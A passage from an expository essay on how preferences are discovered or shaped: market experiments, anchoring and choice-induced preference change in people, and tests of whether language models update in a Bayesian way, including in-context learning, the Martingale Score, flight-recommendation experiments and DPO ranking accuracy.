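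This formal test checks only averages, so someone can pass it while updating their beliefs incorrectly. When $p$ is 0.5, the factor $2p-1$ is zero and the test can't detect any mistake in the next step. An accuser in the witch trials who went from 0.5 to 0.75 whatever he saw would pass. Opposite mistakes can also cancel. Overreaction produces too much movement and underreaction too little, so someone prone to both could pass. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) finds that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets.

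The uninformative pill from the horse-race example also passes the test, since movement and reduction both average 0.06. But it fails if the record continues until the woman hears which horse won. Her uncertainty then falls from 0.25 to zero, so her movement should average 0.25, but it averages 0.37 because the race result so often contradicts what the pill made her believe. With the smudged photograph, her movement averages exactly 0.25. The test is much harder to pass by accident when the record continues until the outcome is known, as the forecasters' records did.

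Records of people's tastes don't end with an announcement of what a mug, say, was really worth to its owner. There may also be no known limits on what it could be worth. Augenblick and Rabin show that without such limits, if someone reports only an expected value, such as how many pounds she expects a thing to turn out to be worth to her, a Bayesian could have produced any sequence of reports. Repeated swings between 1p and 99p are suspicious if the thing must turn out to be worth either nothing or £1, but not if it might be worth anything from minus £1,000 to £1,000. Researchers who study tastes therefore mostly give different people different experiences and compare their tastes afterwards.

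### Practice in a market

In many experiments, people demand far more money to give up a mug than they would pay to get one, although under standard economic theory the two prices should be close. The gap often shrinks when people buy or sell repeatedly. In 1996, the economist Charles Plott explained this with the *discovered preference hypothesis*, according to which people already have a settled preference but at first make mistakes in acting on it. *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?* (Tufano, 2008) quotes Plott as saying that people come to understand what they want "through a process of reflection and practice".

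If Plott is right, people in these markets are learning about preferences they already had. In *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) tested his idea against a rival, the *shaping hypothesis*. It holds that people with vague preferences take the market price as a cue and move their valuations towards it, even though the price is no evidence of what the thing is worth to them. Experience changes valuations under both hypotheses, so the behavioural criterion can't distinguish them.

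The experiment used repeated auctions, and its results partly supported each side. The same three economists summarise them in a later article, *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007). The gap between buying and selling prices shrank with repetition, as Plott would expect, but people's valuations of lotteries also moved towards the prices they had seen.

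Knetsch, Tang and Thaler (2001) show in *The Endowment Effect and Repeated Market Trials* that changing the auction rule can reverse how offers and asking prices change with repetition. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder gets the mug and pays the second-highest bid. In theory it is best to bid what the mug is worth to you, since your bid affects whether you buy but not what you pay. With ten bidders, the second-highest bid is well above most of the others. When people repeated such auctions, offers to buy rose and asking prices fell, so the gap between them shrank. But when the ninth-highest bid set the price for buyers and the ninth-lowest ask set it for sellers, offers fell with repetition and asking prices rose. If practice simply revealed what a mug was worth to people, the rule shouldn't have made this difference.

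Shops sell mugs, so people may have had the shop price in mind. Tufano avoided this by using a mixture of equal parts vinegar and Lucozade, a sweet soft drink. Two hundred people at the University of East Anglia drank a 30 ml sample. Then, in random groups of five or seven, they each stated how much they would have to be paid to drink another 60 ml. The middle answer in each group became its price, and everyone who had asked for less drank the mixture and received that price. Each group did this six times.

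People were assigned to groups at random, so any preferences they brought with them should have made the groups differ only by chance, in the last round as well as the first. In the first round, group membership accounted for 17 percent of the variation in the prices people asked for drinking vinegar, about what chance would produce in groups this small. By the sixth round it accounted for 57 percent, as each group had settled on its own idea of a reasonable price.

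A defender of Plott can reply that correcting a mistake also moves people towards the price. Loomes and colleagues call this *market discipline* and define it as the correction of errors that have cost a person something. The table shows how market discipline differs from shaping, using the example of a woman who asks £5 for her mug but would really be satisfied with £3.

| Market price | What happens | Under market discipline | Under shaping |
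|---|---|---|---|
| £2 | She keeps the mug and loses nothing | She keeps asking £5 | She asks for less |
| £4 | She keeps the mug and misses a gain of £1 | She asks for less | She asks for less |
| £6 | She sells and gains £3 | She keeps asking £5 | She asks for more |

At £4, both hypotheses predict the same change. She may also stop lowering her price once it is just under the market price, still well above £3, because her error then costs her nothing. This could explain some of the bunching in Tufano's groups without anyone's taste changing. An experimenter can detect shaping only by looking at people who face prices like £2 or £6, where they have no costly error to correct.

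Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, did this with 204 people, who each took part in three auctions of eight rounds and sold lotteries instead of mugs. In one auction, the experimenters used uninformative cues to influence the price people expected before anybody had traded. In the other two, they arranged for some people to keep selling at clearly very good prices, and for others never to sell because prices were very bad. People's valuations still moved towards the prices they expected or saw. When the experimenters exposed people to market discipline again, the effect sometimes weakened but did not disappear.

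Other evidence is more favorable to Plott. *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones* reports two experiments in which people showed little tendency to move towards earlier prices but a strong tendency to bid less after a bad result. Loomes and colleagues designed their 2007 experiment to control for shaping, and the gap between buying and selling prices still shrank with practice. They also mention auctions of sandwiches with varying risks of food poisoning, in which shaping was small and vanished when the buyers knew more about what they were buying.

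But one inconsistency, called *preference reversal*, persisted despite practice in the 2007 experiment's repeated markets. Many people choose a good chance of a small prize over a poor chance of a large one, yet put a higher price on the poor chance. Moderate practice did remove the reversal in the experiments that found little movement towards earlier prices, but further practice produced the opposite inconsistency. This is hard to explain if people were getting closer to a settled preference.

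Isoni and colleagues conclude that people have underlying preferences of some kind, which irrelevant prices can influence. This seems about right. To show that a market had helped people discover a preference, an experimenter would have to start similar groups at different prices, let their mistakes cost them money, and find that the groups ended up with similar valuations. The markets of Isoni and colleagues met this test only in part.

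### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

The experiment with social security numbers showed that a number can influence what people will pay even if it doesn't come from a market. In 2003 the economists and psychologists Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported that after an arbitrary number, or *anchor*, has shifted a person's first answer, later answers can still be consistent with it. For example, an anchor might lead one man to ask £1 for drinking a glass of the vinegar mixture and another to ask £3. If the first man then asks £2 for two glasses and the second asks £6, each is being consistent, because he wants more money for more vinegar.

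An economist who recorded only these answers would find two well-behaved sets of preferences, with no sign that each man might have given the other's prices if he had seen the other's anchor. Consistency over time is therefore poor evidence that a person has discovered what he wants, since he may only be remembering his first answer and scaling it up. Loomes and colleagues report that Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found anchors still influenced valuations in repeated markets, where one might have expected practice to gradually remove the effect.

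Anchors don't always have an effect. Before the first round, Tufano asked his vinegar drinkers a question that mentioned 5p, 25p or £1.25, and the amount had no significant effect on the payments they asked for. He suspects this was because his subjects accepted or rejected each of thirty prices, while those in the original study named a price themselves. Isoni and colleagues also used lists of prices but did shift people's valuations, so a list doesn't always prevent such shifts. However, they changed what people expected the market price to be, which may be harder to disregard than a number in a preliminary question.

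An anchor changes what people do, so they have learned something by the behavioural criterion, even though an arbitrary number carries no information about whether someone minds drinking vinegar. As with market prices, if people who started from different anchors came to agree, that would be better evidence that they had discovered a taste.

### Liking what one has chosen

People may also come to like a thing because they chose it. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had people rate a set of items, choose between two of them, and then rate the set again. In studies of this kind, ratings of the chosen item tend to rise and ratings of the rejected one tend to fall, a result psychologists call *spreading*. Psychologists have commonly viewed it as a way of reducing *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding thoughts that conflict with each other or with one's actions (Lee and Holyoak,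 2023). For example, someone who has just turned down a poster she likes can feel better by deciding she never liked it much.

If this is right, choosing changes preferences. Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), argue that people whose tastes never changed would produce the same results. Ratings are imprecise, so a choice gives the experimenter extra information about what someone liked from the start.

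For example, an experimenter might pick out people who rated each of two posters 6 out of 10. Half of them really like the first poster at 7 and the second at 5, and the other half like them the other way round, so every first rating was off by a point. They all choose the poster they really prefer. If their second ratings are accurate on average, the chosen poster rises from 6 to 7 and the rejected one falls from 6 to 5. Ratings have spread by 2 points although nobody's taste has changed. If a quarter of them chose the wrong poster by mistake, the average spread would still be 1 point.

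Using a control group, as Brehm did, doesn't solve the problem. On average, about a quarter of people choose the item they had rated lower, and researchers often excluded them from the analysis. Researchers can't exclude the matching people from a control group that never chooses, because they can't tell who would have chosen the lower-rated item. The groups therefore differ in their original tastes even before the second rating.

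An experiment with four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys had a similar flaw. The experimenters found three stickers that a child seemed to like equally and let the child choose between two of them, A and B. A child who took A then chose between B and the third sticker, C. Children took B only 37 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent when the experimenters had given them A instead of letting them choose. This looks as if rejecting B had made them like it less.

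But Chen and Risen point out that a child with even slight fixed preferences should take B less than half the time. Three of the six possible rankings of the stickers put A above B: ABC, ACB and CAB. C ranks above B in two of those three. If all six rankings were equally likely at the start, and children always took the sticker they liked better, they would take B one time in three without changing their minds. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* makes the same criticism of such experiments. It also reports a new experiment in which people were asked specifically to compare the items. The results gave no evidence that choosing had changed their preferences.

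Chen and Risen tested their argument by varying when people made a choice. Students ranked fifteen art prints twice and chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made the choice before the second ranking, as in Brehm's method, and half made it afterwards. The table shows the average number of places by which the chosen print rose and the rejected one fell, added together.

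| | Chose before the second ranking | Chose after the second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 80 students | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Second experiment, 100 students | 1.94 | 0.94 |

A choice can't affect a ranking that has already happened, so the numbers on the right must come from tastes the students already had. In the first experiment, the two groups didn't differ significantly. In the second, the students knew they would get the print they chose, which gave them more reason to justify the choice. Those who chose early then showed about twice as much spreading, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Given these results, choosing may have a real effect, but Brehm's method would have greatly overstated it.

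Chen and Risen's theorem has held up less well than the experiments. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that it is mathematically incorrect as stated, though a version of it can be recovered. Noisy ratings and stable preferences don't guarantee spreading in general, but they can still produce it, as in the poster example. Alós-Ferrer and Shi also note that researchers have found spreading after *blind choices*, in which people choose without knowing which option is which. A blind choice can't reveal what a person already liked, so Chen and Risen's argument doesn't apply to it.

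In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (2021), Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined the results of experiments designed to avoid the artefact and concluded that choosing does change preferences. This is stronger evidence than the half-century of studies that used Brehm's original method, because repeating a flawed comparison makes the result more precise without removing the flaw.

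The change may also last. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes an experiment in which people chose between holiday destinations they had rated similarly. They rated the chosen ones higher immediately afterwards and again three years later, but not when a computer had told them what to choose. These results don't by themselves rule out Chen and Risen's explanation, because only a person's own choice reveals anything about their taste, and a taste they already had could easily last three years.

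If choosing does change ratings, people may still have learned something about themselves. When the student takes the print she ranked ninth, her choice gives both her and the experimenter new evidence about her taste. She may conclude that she likes the print more than she realised, and raise her rating for the same reason the experimenter would raise his estimate. That would be ordinary learning from evidence and would not require any discomfort.

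The same explanation doesn't work for blind choices. If a woman picks one of two sealed envelopes and then likes the holiday named inside it better, she learned nothing about the holidays from choosing. Yet if the chosen holiday gains as much as the other loses, her ratings still balance on average, as the grandmother's beliefs did when she reached into the fridge without looking. Blind-choice experiments are therefore the best evidence that choosing can change a preference, but they give the least reason to think that anyone discovered one.

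Experimenters could test whether people discover their tastes through choosing by comparing how well ratings made before and after a choice predict what people enjoy a month later. If people do, ratings made after an ordinary choice should predict later enjoyment better than ratings made before it. Ratings made after a blind choice should predict it no better than ratings made before. If they predicted it better, choosing would probably have created part of the taste.

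## Tests of language models that adapt without retraining

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text one word or part of a word at a time. Its output depends on the text so far and on billions of numbers called *parameters*, which developers set by training the model on a huge collection of text. The parameters normally stay fixed while people use the model, but its answers often improve when the prompt contains a few solved examples. If someone types three nouns from an invented language with their plurals, then a fourth noun, the model will probably supply the right plural. In a new conversation, it will have no trace of the invented language.

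This is *in-context learning*. *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning* (2023) contrasts it with *in-weights learning*, in which training changes the parameters.

If learning is a lasting change inside the learner, the model learned nothing, because the conversation did not change its parameters. But De Houwer and his colleagues require only that regularities in the environment change behaviour. The plurals in the prompt are a regularity, so by this definition the model learned the rule.

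De Wynter (2025) argues in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* that in-context learning fits the mathematical definition of learning, even though a model doesn't explicitly encode the examples it reads and has to rely on its earlier knowledge and the prompt. The definition comes from the theory of *PAC learning* ("probably approximately correct"). Roughly, a system can learn a task if enough examples make it very likely to be right about nearly all new cases from the same source. According to DAIR.AI's summary of the paper, de Wynter gave four language models up to 100 examples of tasks from nine families based on formal grammars, and collected 1.89 million predictions per model. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples.

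This is close to a behavioural criterion plus a standard of accuracy. A system can meet it even if its opinions follow no law as they change, so the formal criteria need separate tests.

### How a fixed program can update

Imagine a bag with equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. Engineers train a program on many rounds of a game. In each round, somebody draws a coin and tosses it repeatedly, and the program predicts each toss from the ones before. Training adjusts the program's parameters to reduce the average squared error of its predictions. Nobody tells the program that there are two kinds of coin.

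In 1,000 typical rounds, each kind of coin comes up 500 times. The first toss lands heads in 400 rounds with the first kind and 100 with the second. In the 500 rounds that start with heads, the second toss also lands heads 320 + 20 = 340 times. After one head, the prediction with the smallest average error is therefore 340/500 = 0.68. Bayes's theorem gives the same answer. One head raises the probability of the first kind of coin from 0.5 to 0.8, so the probability of another head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After two heads, both methods give 0.76. Training that reduces the error far enough will therefore produce a program that predicts as a Bayesian would.

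After the engineers freeze the parameters, the program's prediction still rises from 0.5 to 0.68 to 0.76 as heads come up, because its memory of the current round changes. In this game, that memory only has to store how many more heads than tails have come up.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, make this argument for programs with a memory that train on many related tasks. They say such training turns the hard problem of probabilistic inference into the easier one of fitting a curve to data. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the argument on prediction tasks and on *bandit* tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between gambles with unknown odds. The trained agents behaved like ideal Bayesian agents and had a similar computational structure, in that one kind of agent could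 approximately simulate the other.

The frozen program gets its prior from the bag of coins it trained on. If a new coin always lands heads, the program's predicted probability of heads will climb towards 0.8 but never exceed it. The program can only identify which familiar kind of coin it has, not learn a new kind. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion about language models. Its analysis suggests that when the training text is a mixture of many hidden tasks, in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it.

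### Predictions from invented data

It is an open question whether real language models behave like the program in the game, because text from the internet is much messier than a bag of coins and training never reaches the lowest possible error. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested models that companies released between 2020 and 2023 in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*

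Let $Z_i$ be the result of toss $i$. After $n$ tosses whose order doesn't matter, a Bayesian's probability for heads on the next toss must equal her probability for heads on any later one:

$$P(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n)=P(Z_{n+k}=z\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n)$$

To check this, Falck and colleagues gave a model some real data and had it generate more, adding each generated result to the prompt. Generated data contain no new information, so they shouldn't change the model's predictions on average. The coin program passes this test. After one head, it generates another head with probability 0.68, which raises its predicted probability of heads to 0.76, or a tail, which lowers it to 0.5. The average is 0.68 × 0.76 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.68, the same as before.

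With 50 real coin tosses and 25 invented ones, most of the language models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, though GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. With 100 invented tosses, more models fell outside it. With numbers from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed a test that used sentences about patients' symptoms and diseases. A separate test measured how quickly a model's uncertainty shrank as it saw more real tosses. Uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, while Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

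Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. The drift over long stretches is weaker evidence for this than the other failures, because small slips accumulate. As they note, a model with a small chance of going astray at each step will probably do so eventually. If that chance is 1 percent, the model has a 22 percent chance of going astray within 25 steps and a 63 percent chance within 100. The failures on short stretches of numbers and sentences are harder to explain this way.

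Passing the test wouldn't have shown much either, since a program that gives heads probability 0.5 whatever it has seen also passes.

In 2025, Gupta and colleagues reported a more favourable result in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They found that language models may start with a biased estimate of a coin's probability of heads, but can update it much as Bayes's theorem requires after seeing enough tosses. The result may therefore depend on the task as well as the model.

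### Reasoning that favours the first opinion

Many newer models write out their reasoning before answering, which gives their stated opinion time to change. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether the direction of the change was predictable. A second model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and rated from 0 to 1 how strongly each step supported a claim. He and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the changes:

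$$\text{change in belief}=M\times\text{earlier belief}+\text{constant}$$

The slope $M$ is the Martingale Score. It should be close to zero if earlier opinions don't predict the changes. A positive score means that high opinions tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment*.

The tests covered GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two versions of Llama 4, all from 2024 or 2025. The models forecast events, gave opinions on disputed topics from an online forum, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper. When a model reasoned step by step on its own, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, type of question and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for disputed topics. At a score of 0.1, a belief of 0.9 will on average move up by 0.05 more in one step than a belief of 0.4.

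Telling models to think critically made little difference overall. But having two copies of a model debate each other seemed to help with forecasts, where none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

Random errors by the judge are unlikely to explain the positive scores. If it rates an opinion too high at one step, its next rating will probably be lower, which pushes the score down. A more serious possibility is that a model states an opinion cautiously at first and more firmly later, so the judge records a growing belief when only the wording has changed. But the forecasts were less accurate in the settings where the score was further from zero, so the entrenchment doesn't look harmless. He and colleagues could not show such a link for the paper decisions.

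The score also misses some violations. If every belief rose by 0.1 at each step, the slope would be zero, because the constant in the equation would absorb the whole change.

### Guessing which flight someone wants

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested models on preferences. A simulated traveller and an assistant interact for five rounds. In each round, the assistant sees the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of each of three flights, and recommends one flight. The traveller then reveals which flight is best for them.

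Each traveller has a number from −1 to 1, in steps of 0.5, for each of the four features. For price, −1 is a strong preference for a low price, 0 is indifference and 1 is a strong preference for a high price. The traveller multiplies each feature's value by its number, adds up the results, and picks the flight with the highest total. There are 624 possible travellers, including some who prefer long, expensive flights.

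The ideal Bayesian assistant starts by treating all 624 possible travellers as equally likely. Suppose the traveller picks a nonstop flight of 4 hours 24 minutes for $750 over a two-stop flight of more than 10 hours for $100. The assistant rules out everybody who would have chosen differently. The remaining travellers may want to arrive quickly, avoid changing planes or spend a lot of money, and the choices in later rounds help to separate them.

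This is an unusually clean case of learning a preference. The experimenters fix the traveller's numbers before the first round, no recommendation can alter them, and the assistant sees the right answer whatever it recommends. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable. If an assistant doesn't improve, it must be failing to use the evidence, because it can't rig the answer.

After each round, Qiu and colleagues measured how often the assistant picked the traveller's favourite flight in 100 new sets of three. Random guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. They also had people take the assistant's role for 48 of the travellers.

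| Assistant | Correct after round 1 (%) | Correct after round 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37 | 40 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 38 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| People | 39 | 47 |
| Ideal Bayesian | 58 | 81 |

Most of the models gained little after the first round. Llama 3 70B gained 13 points, but the ideal Bayesian gained 23 and was as accurate after one round as Llama was after five. The models didn't improve meaningfully when they were asked to reason step by step, when they were given the flights' features as plain numbers, or when the conversation was extended to 30 rounds. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores don't show how well the strongest models of 2026 would do.

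### Teaching with guesses instead of answers

Qiu and colleagues then trained the three smallest models further on recorded conversations, ten for each traveller. In one version, the recorded assistant was an oracle that always recommended the traveller's favourite flight. In the other, it was the ideal Bayesian, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds. The models trained on the Bayesian's guesses did better. For Gemma 2 9B, the percentages correct were:

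| Gemma 2 9B | Flights, round 1 | Flights, round 5 | Hotels, final round | Web shopping, final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37 | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| Trained on correct answers | 50 | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| Trained on the Bayesian's guesses | 57 | 76 | 66 | 73 |

The other two models ranked in the same order on every task. None of the models had trained on hotels or shopping, and nobody had built an ideal Bayesian for the shopping test, which used descriptions of real products.

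Training on the Bayesian's guesses works better than training on correct answers, even though the guesses are sometimes wrong. Each guess depends only on evidence that the model can also see. The oracle, however, recommends the traveller's favourite flight in the first round, when nothing in the conversation indicates what the traveller likes. A model trained to copy these recommendations sees answers it couldn't have worked out, and these average out only over many conversations. With enough data, training on correct answers should eventually produce a Bayesian too, by the reasoning in the coin game, where the program learned from real tosses. With about 6,000 conversations, the cleaner signal from the guesses probably matters a great deal. Qiu and colleagues themselves suggest that the guesses train a model to stay uncertain.

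They also tested the models on choices by 500 real people, who first stated their preferences and then chose flights from five sets. The untrained models did well from the start and didn't improve. Most people like cheap flights, so a model that always recommended something cheap would suit many travellers without learning anything about any of them. A single accuracy score wouldn't show this, so it matters whether accuracy rises from round to round. Accuracy did rise for the trained models, and those trained on the Bayesian's guesses again did better than those trained on correct answers.

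Every method was less accurate with real people than with simulated travellers, partly because people's choices didn't always match the preferences they had stated. With real people, the models trained on the ideal Bayesian assistant's guesses outperformed that assistant. It assumes that choices are perfectly consistent, so one careless click can badly mislead it, and it was ideal only for the simulated travellers. The experimenters also had no hidden numbers to check against for real people, only what they said and what they picked. Where the two disagreed, somebody would have to decide which was the preference.

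### Does a good imitation update?

A model trained on a Bayesian's recommendations might reproduce them without doing anything like updating. In principle, a program could store a huge table of every possible conversation and the recommendation the Bayesian would make in each. It would pass any test of behaviour by looking up the answers.

The trained models can't work this way. The features allow 3,993 different flights, so a single round could present any of more than 60 billion ordered sets of three, and the models trained on only a few thousand conversations. They must have learned some general method, as their results with hotels also suggest. But that method could still be a shortcut that agrees with Bayes's theorem most of the time without estimating what the traveller wants.

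Qiu and colleagues asked the models directly about the traveller's preferences, for example by having the traveller ask the model to rate from 1 to 5 how much the traveller cared about price. Recommendations calculated from these answers were generally better than the models' own. The models could therefore report information about the traveller that they didn't fully use when choosing a flight.

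Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internals of the trained versions of Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 model, after first comparing their recommendations with those of the ideal Bayesian. The version trained on the Bayesian's guesses agreed with the ideal Bayesian 84 percent of the time, and the version trained on correct answers agreed 69 percent of the time. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either version, as Bayes's theorem requires.

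They then used *probes*, simple formulas fitted to predict something from the numbers a model computes while reading a text. Probes on the middle layers of both trained versions recovered a fair approximation of the ideal Bayesian's probabilities for the traveller's preferences. The probes were more accurate for the version trained on guesses, and they failed on the untrained model.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use in its answer, so Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether changing that information changed the model's recommendations. They averaged the model's internal numbers over 500 conversations in which the evidence pointed strongly to one preference, such as a wish for low prices, and mixed this average into the model's computation during another conversation. If the model uses its estimate of the traveller, its recommendation should change whenever the Bayesian's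 would, and otherwise stay the same. With both kinds of case counting equally, this happened 77 percent of the time in the version trained on guesses and 52 percent in the version trained on correct answers, which is about chance. Mixing in random numbers of the same size hardly changed the recommendations, so the disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect.

They also fed the probes' estimates into the ideal Bayesian's formula for choosing a flight. This raised agreement with the Bayesian by only 2 points, to 86 percent, for the version trained on guesses, so that version already used its estimates about as well as possible. Agreement rose by 9 points, to 78 percent, for the other version, which therefore had information about the traveller that it didn't use in its recommendations.

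This is much better evidence of updating than matching recommendations are. The model trained on guesses has an internal estimate that changes with the traveller's choices, and changing the estimate changes the recommendation. But the evidence has gaps. Changing the model in one place had no effect, so the changes had to cover many words and eight layers at once. In the upper layers, the probes could still read the estimate, but altering it there no longer changed the recommendation.

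It is also unclear whether the model revises its opinion after each round or goes back over all the traveller's choices each time it has to answer. Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked parts of the flow of information so that the model could use only one of these methods. Its agreement with the Bayesian fell from 84 percent to 68 percent when it could only gather the evidence in one go, and to 56 percent when it could only pass an opinion from each round to the next. Gathering the evidence in one go seems closer to what the model does, though neither method fully describes it. Bayes's theorem gives the same posterior either way, so the formal criteria don't favour either method. But someone who thinks learning means revising an existing opinion would have more reason to doubt that the model learns.

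## Systems trained on people's ratings and clicks

Developers often train a chatbot on people's preferences before they release it, and this training changes the model's parameters. Raters compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The training then makes the model more likely to write the kind of answer they chose. Recommender systems, which pick the videos or news stories that a website shows each visitor, learn in a similar way from clicks. The simulated traveller who chose flights had tastes that no recommendation could alter, but a system that learns from real people may also change their tastes.

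### From a choice to a score

Suppose somebody asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. Answer A tells them to blot the stain with cold water, and answer B tells them to scrub it with hot water. Most raters prefer A. To turn such choices into numbers, developers usually assume the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a request $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring A depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

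$$P(A\succ B\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, about 73 percent of raters should prefer A. If 90 percent of them do, the difference between the two rewards should be about 2.2.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to the raters' choices, using this formula. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty with strength $\beta$ keeps the chatbot close to the *reference model*, the version it started from.

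*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. It defines an answer's reward by how much training has changed the answer's probability:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the chatbot's current probability of writing the answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's. Suppose the reference model writes A with probability 0.01 and B with probability 0.04, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training moves A to 0.02 and B to 0.03. A's reward is now 0.1 × log 2 = 0.069 and B's is 0.1 × log 0.75 = −0.029, so the formula gives a 52 percent chance that a rater prefers A, up from 50 percent. Training adjusts the chatbot to reduce the *loss*, which is minus the logarithm of this chance. The loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.645, even though the chatbot is still more likely to write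 B than A.

People use "preference learning" to mean three things. A model *fits the ratings* if it assigns high probability to the choices the raters made. It *ranks new answers* well if it puts them in the order the raters would have chosen. It *finds out what people want* only if those choices are also good evidence of what people want.

### Models that fit the ratings but rank badly

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested the common belief that this training makes preferred answers more probable than rejected ones. They defined *ranking accuracy* as the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. The chatbot in the carpet example gets its pair wrong by this measure.

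In a test on pairs of answers from the AlpacaFarm dataset, four trained chatbots of the time, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B, had ranking accuracies between 40 and 42 percent, worse than tossing a coin. Length is probably part of the reason. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so longer answers are usually less probable, but raters often prefer them. Correcting for length raised accuracy to 53 or 54 percent.

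Chen and colleagues also worked out what perfect training would achieve. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefer A, the probabilities after perfect training by either method satisfy

$$\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi^*(B\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If 60 percent of raters prefer A and $\beta$ is 0.1, the last factor is 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58, so A would go from a quarter as probable as B to about 14 times as probable. If $\beta$ is 1, the factor is only 1.5, and B would remain more probable than A even after perfect training. For typical values of $\beta$, the four chatbots could have reached between 73 and 99 percent, so they fell short by 19 to 59 percentage points.

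DPO's loss can fall a long way without correcting a ranking. Let $c$ be the logarithm of how many times more probable B is than A under the reference model. Chen and colleagues prove that the trained model ranks the pair correctly exactly when its loss on that pair is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. In the carpet example, this threshold is 0.626, so a loss of 0.645 isn't low enough. For long answers, the threshold can be far lower. Suppose A is B with 100 words added, and the reference model gives each added word a probability of 0.6. A then starts out about $e^{51}$ times less probable than B, and the loss has to fall below about 0.006.

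Chen and colleagues saw this when they trained models with DPO. They followed 1,000 training pairs in one run of Pythia 2.8B, a small language model. When the model's loss on unseen pairs was lowest, it had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the pairs it had originally ranked wrongly. Training had mostly widened the gap in pairs the model already ranked correctly.

A model with low ranking accuracy may still write good answers, because it might never write either of the two answers in a test pair. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Developers more often use the *win rate*, which is how often a judge prefers a model's answers to another model's. In the experiments on Pythia, the two measures rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

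One could also defend DPO by using its own rewards to rank the answers. DPO passes this test in the carpet example, because A's reward is higher than B's. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that this kind of accuracy measures how often training has raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's, which doesn't imply that the preferred answer is now more probable. Chen and colleagues think the actual probabilities matter more in practice, because they determine what the chatbot writes.

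A model can be much better at recognizing preferred answers than at writing them. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on routes through networks, where the preferred answer was a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. The model's DPO-style rewards ranked the correct route higher in 99.3 percent of new pairs, but when asked to write a route, the model never produced a correct one. These rewards depend on how much training raises an answer's probability. If a correct route's probability rises tenfold from one in a trillion, its reward is high, but the model will still practically never write it.

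### What newer methods improve

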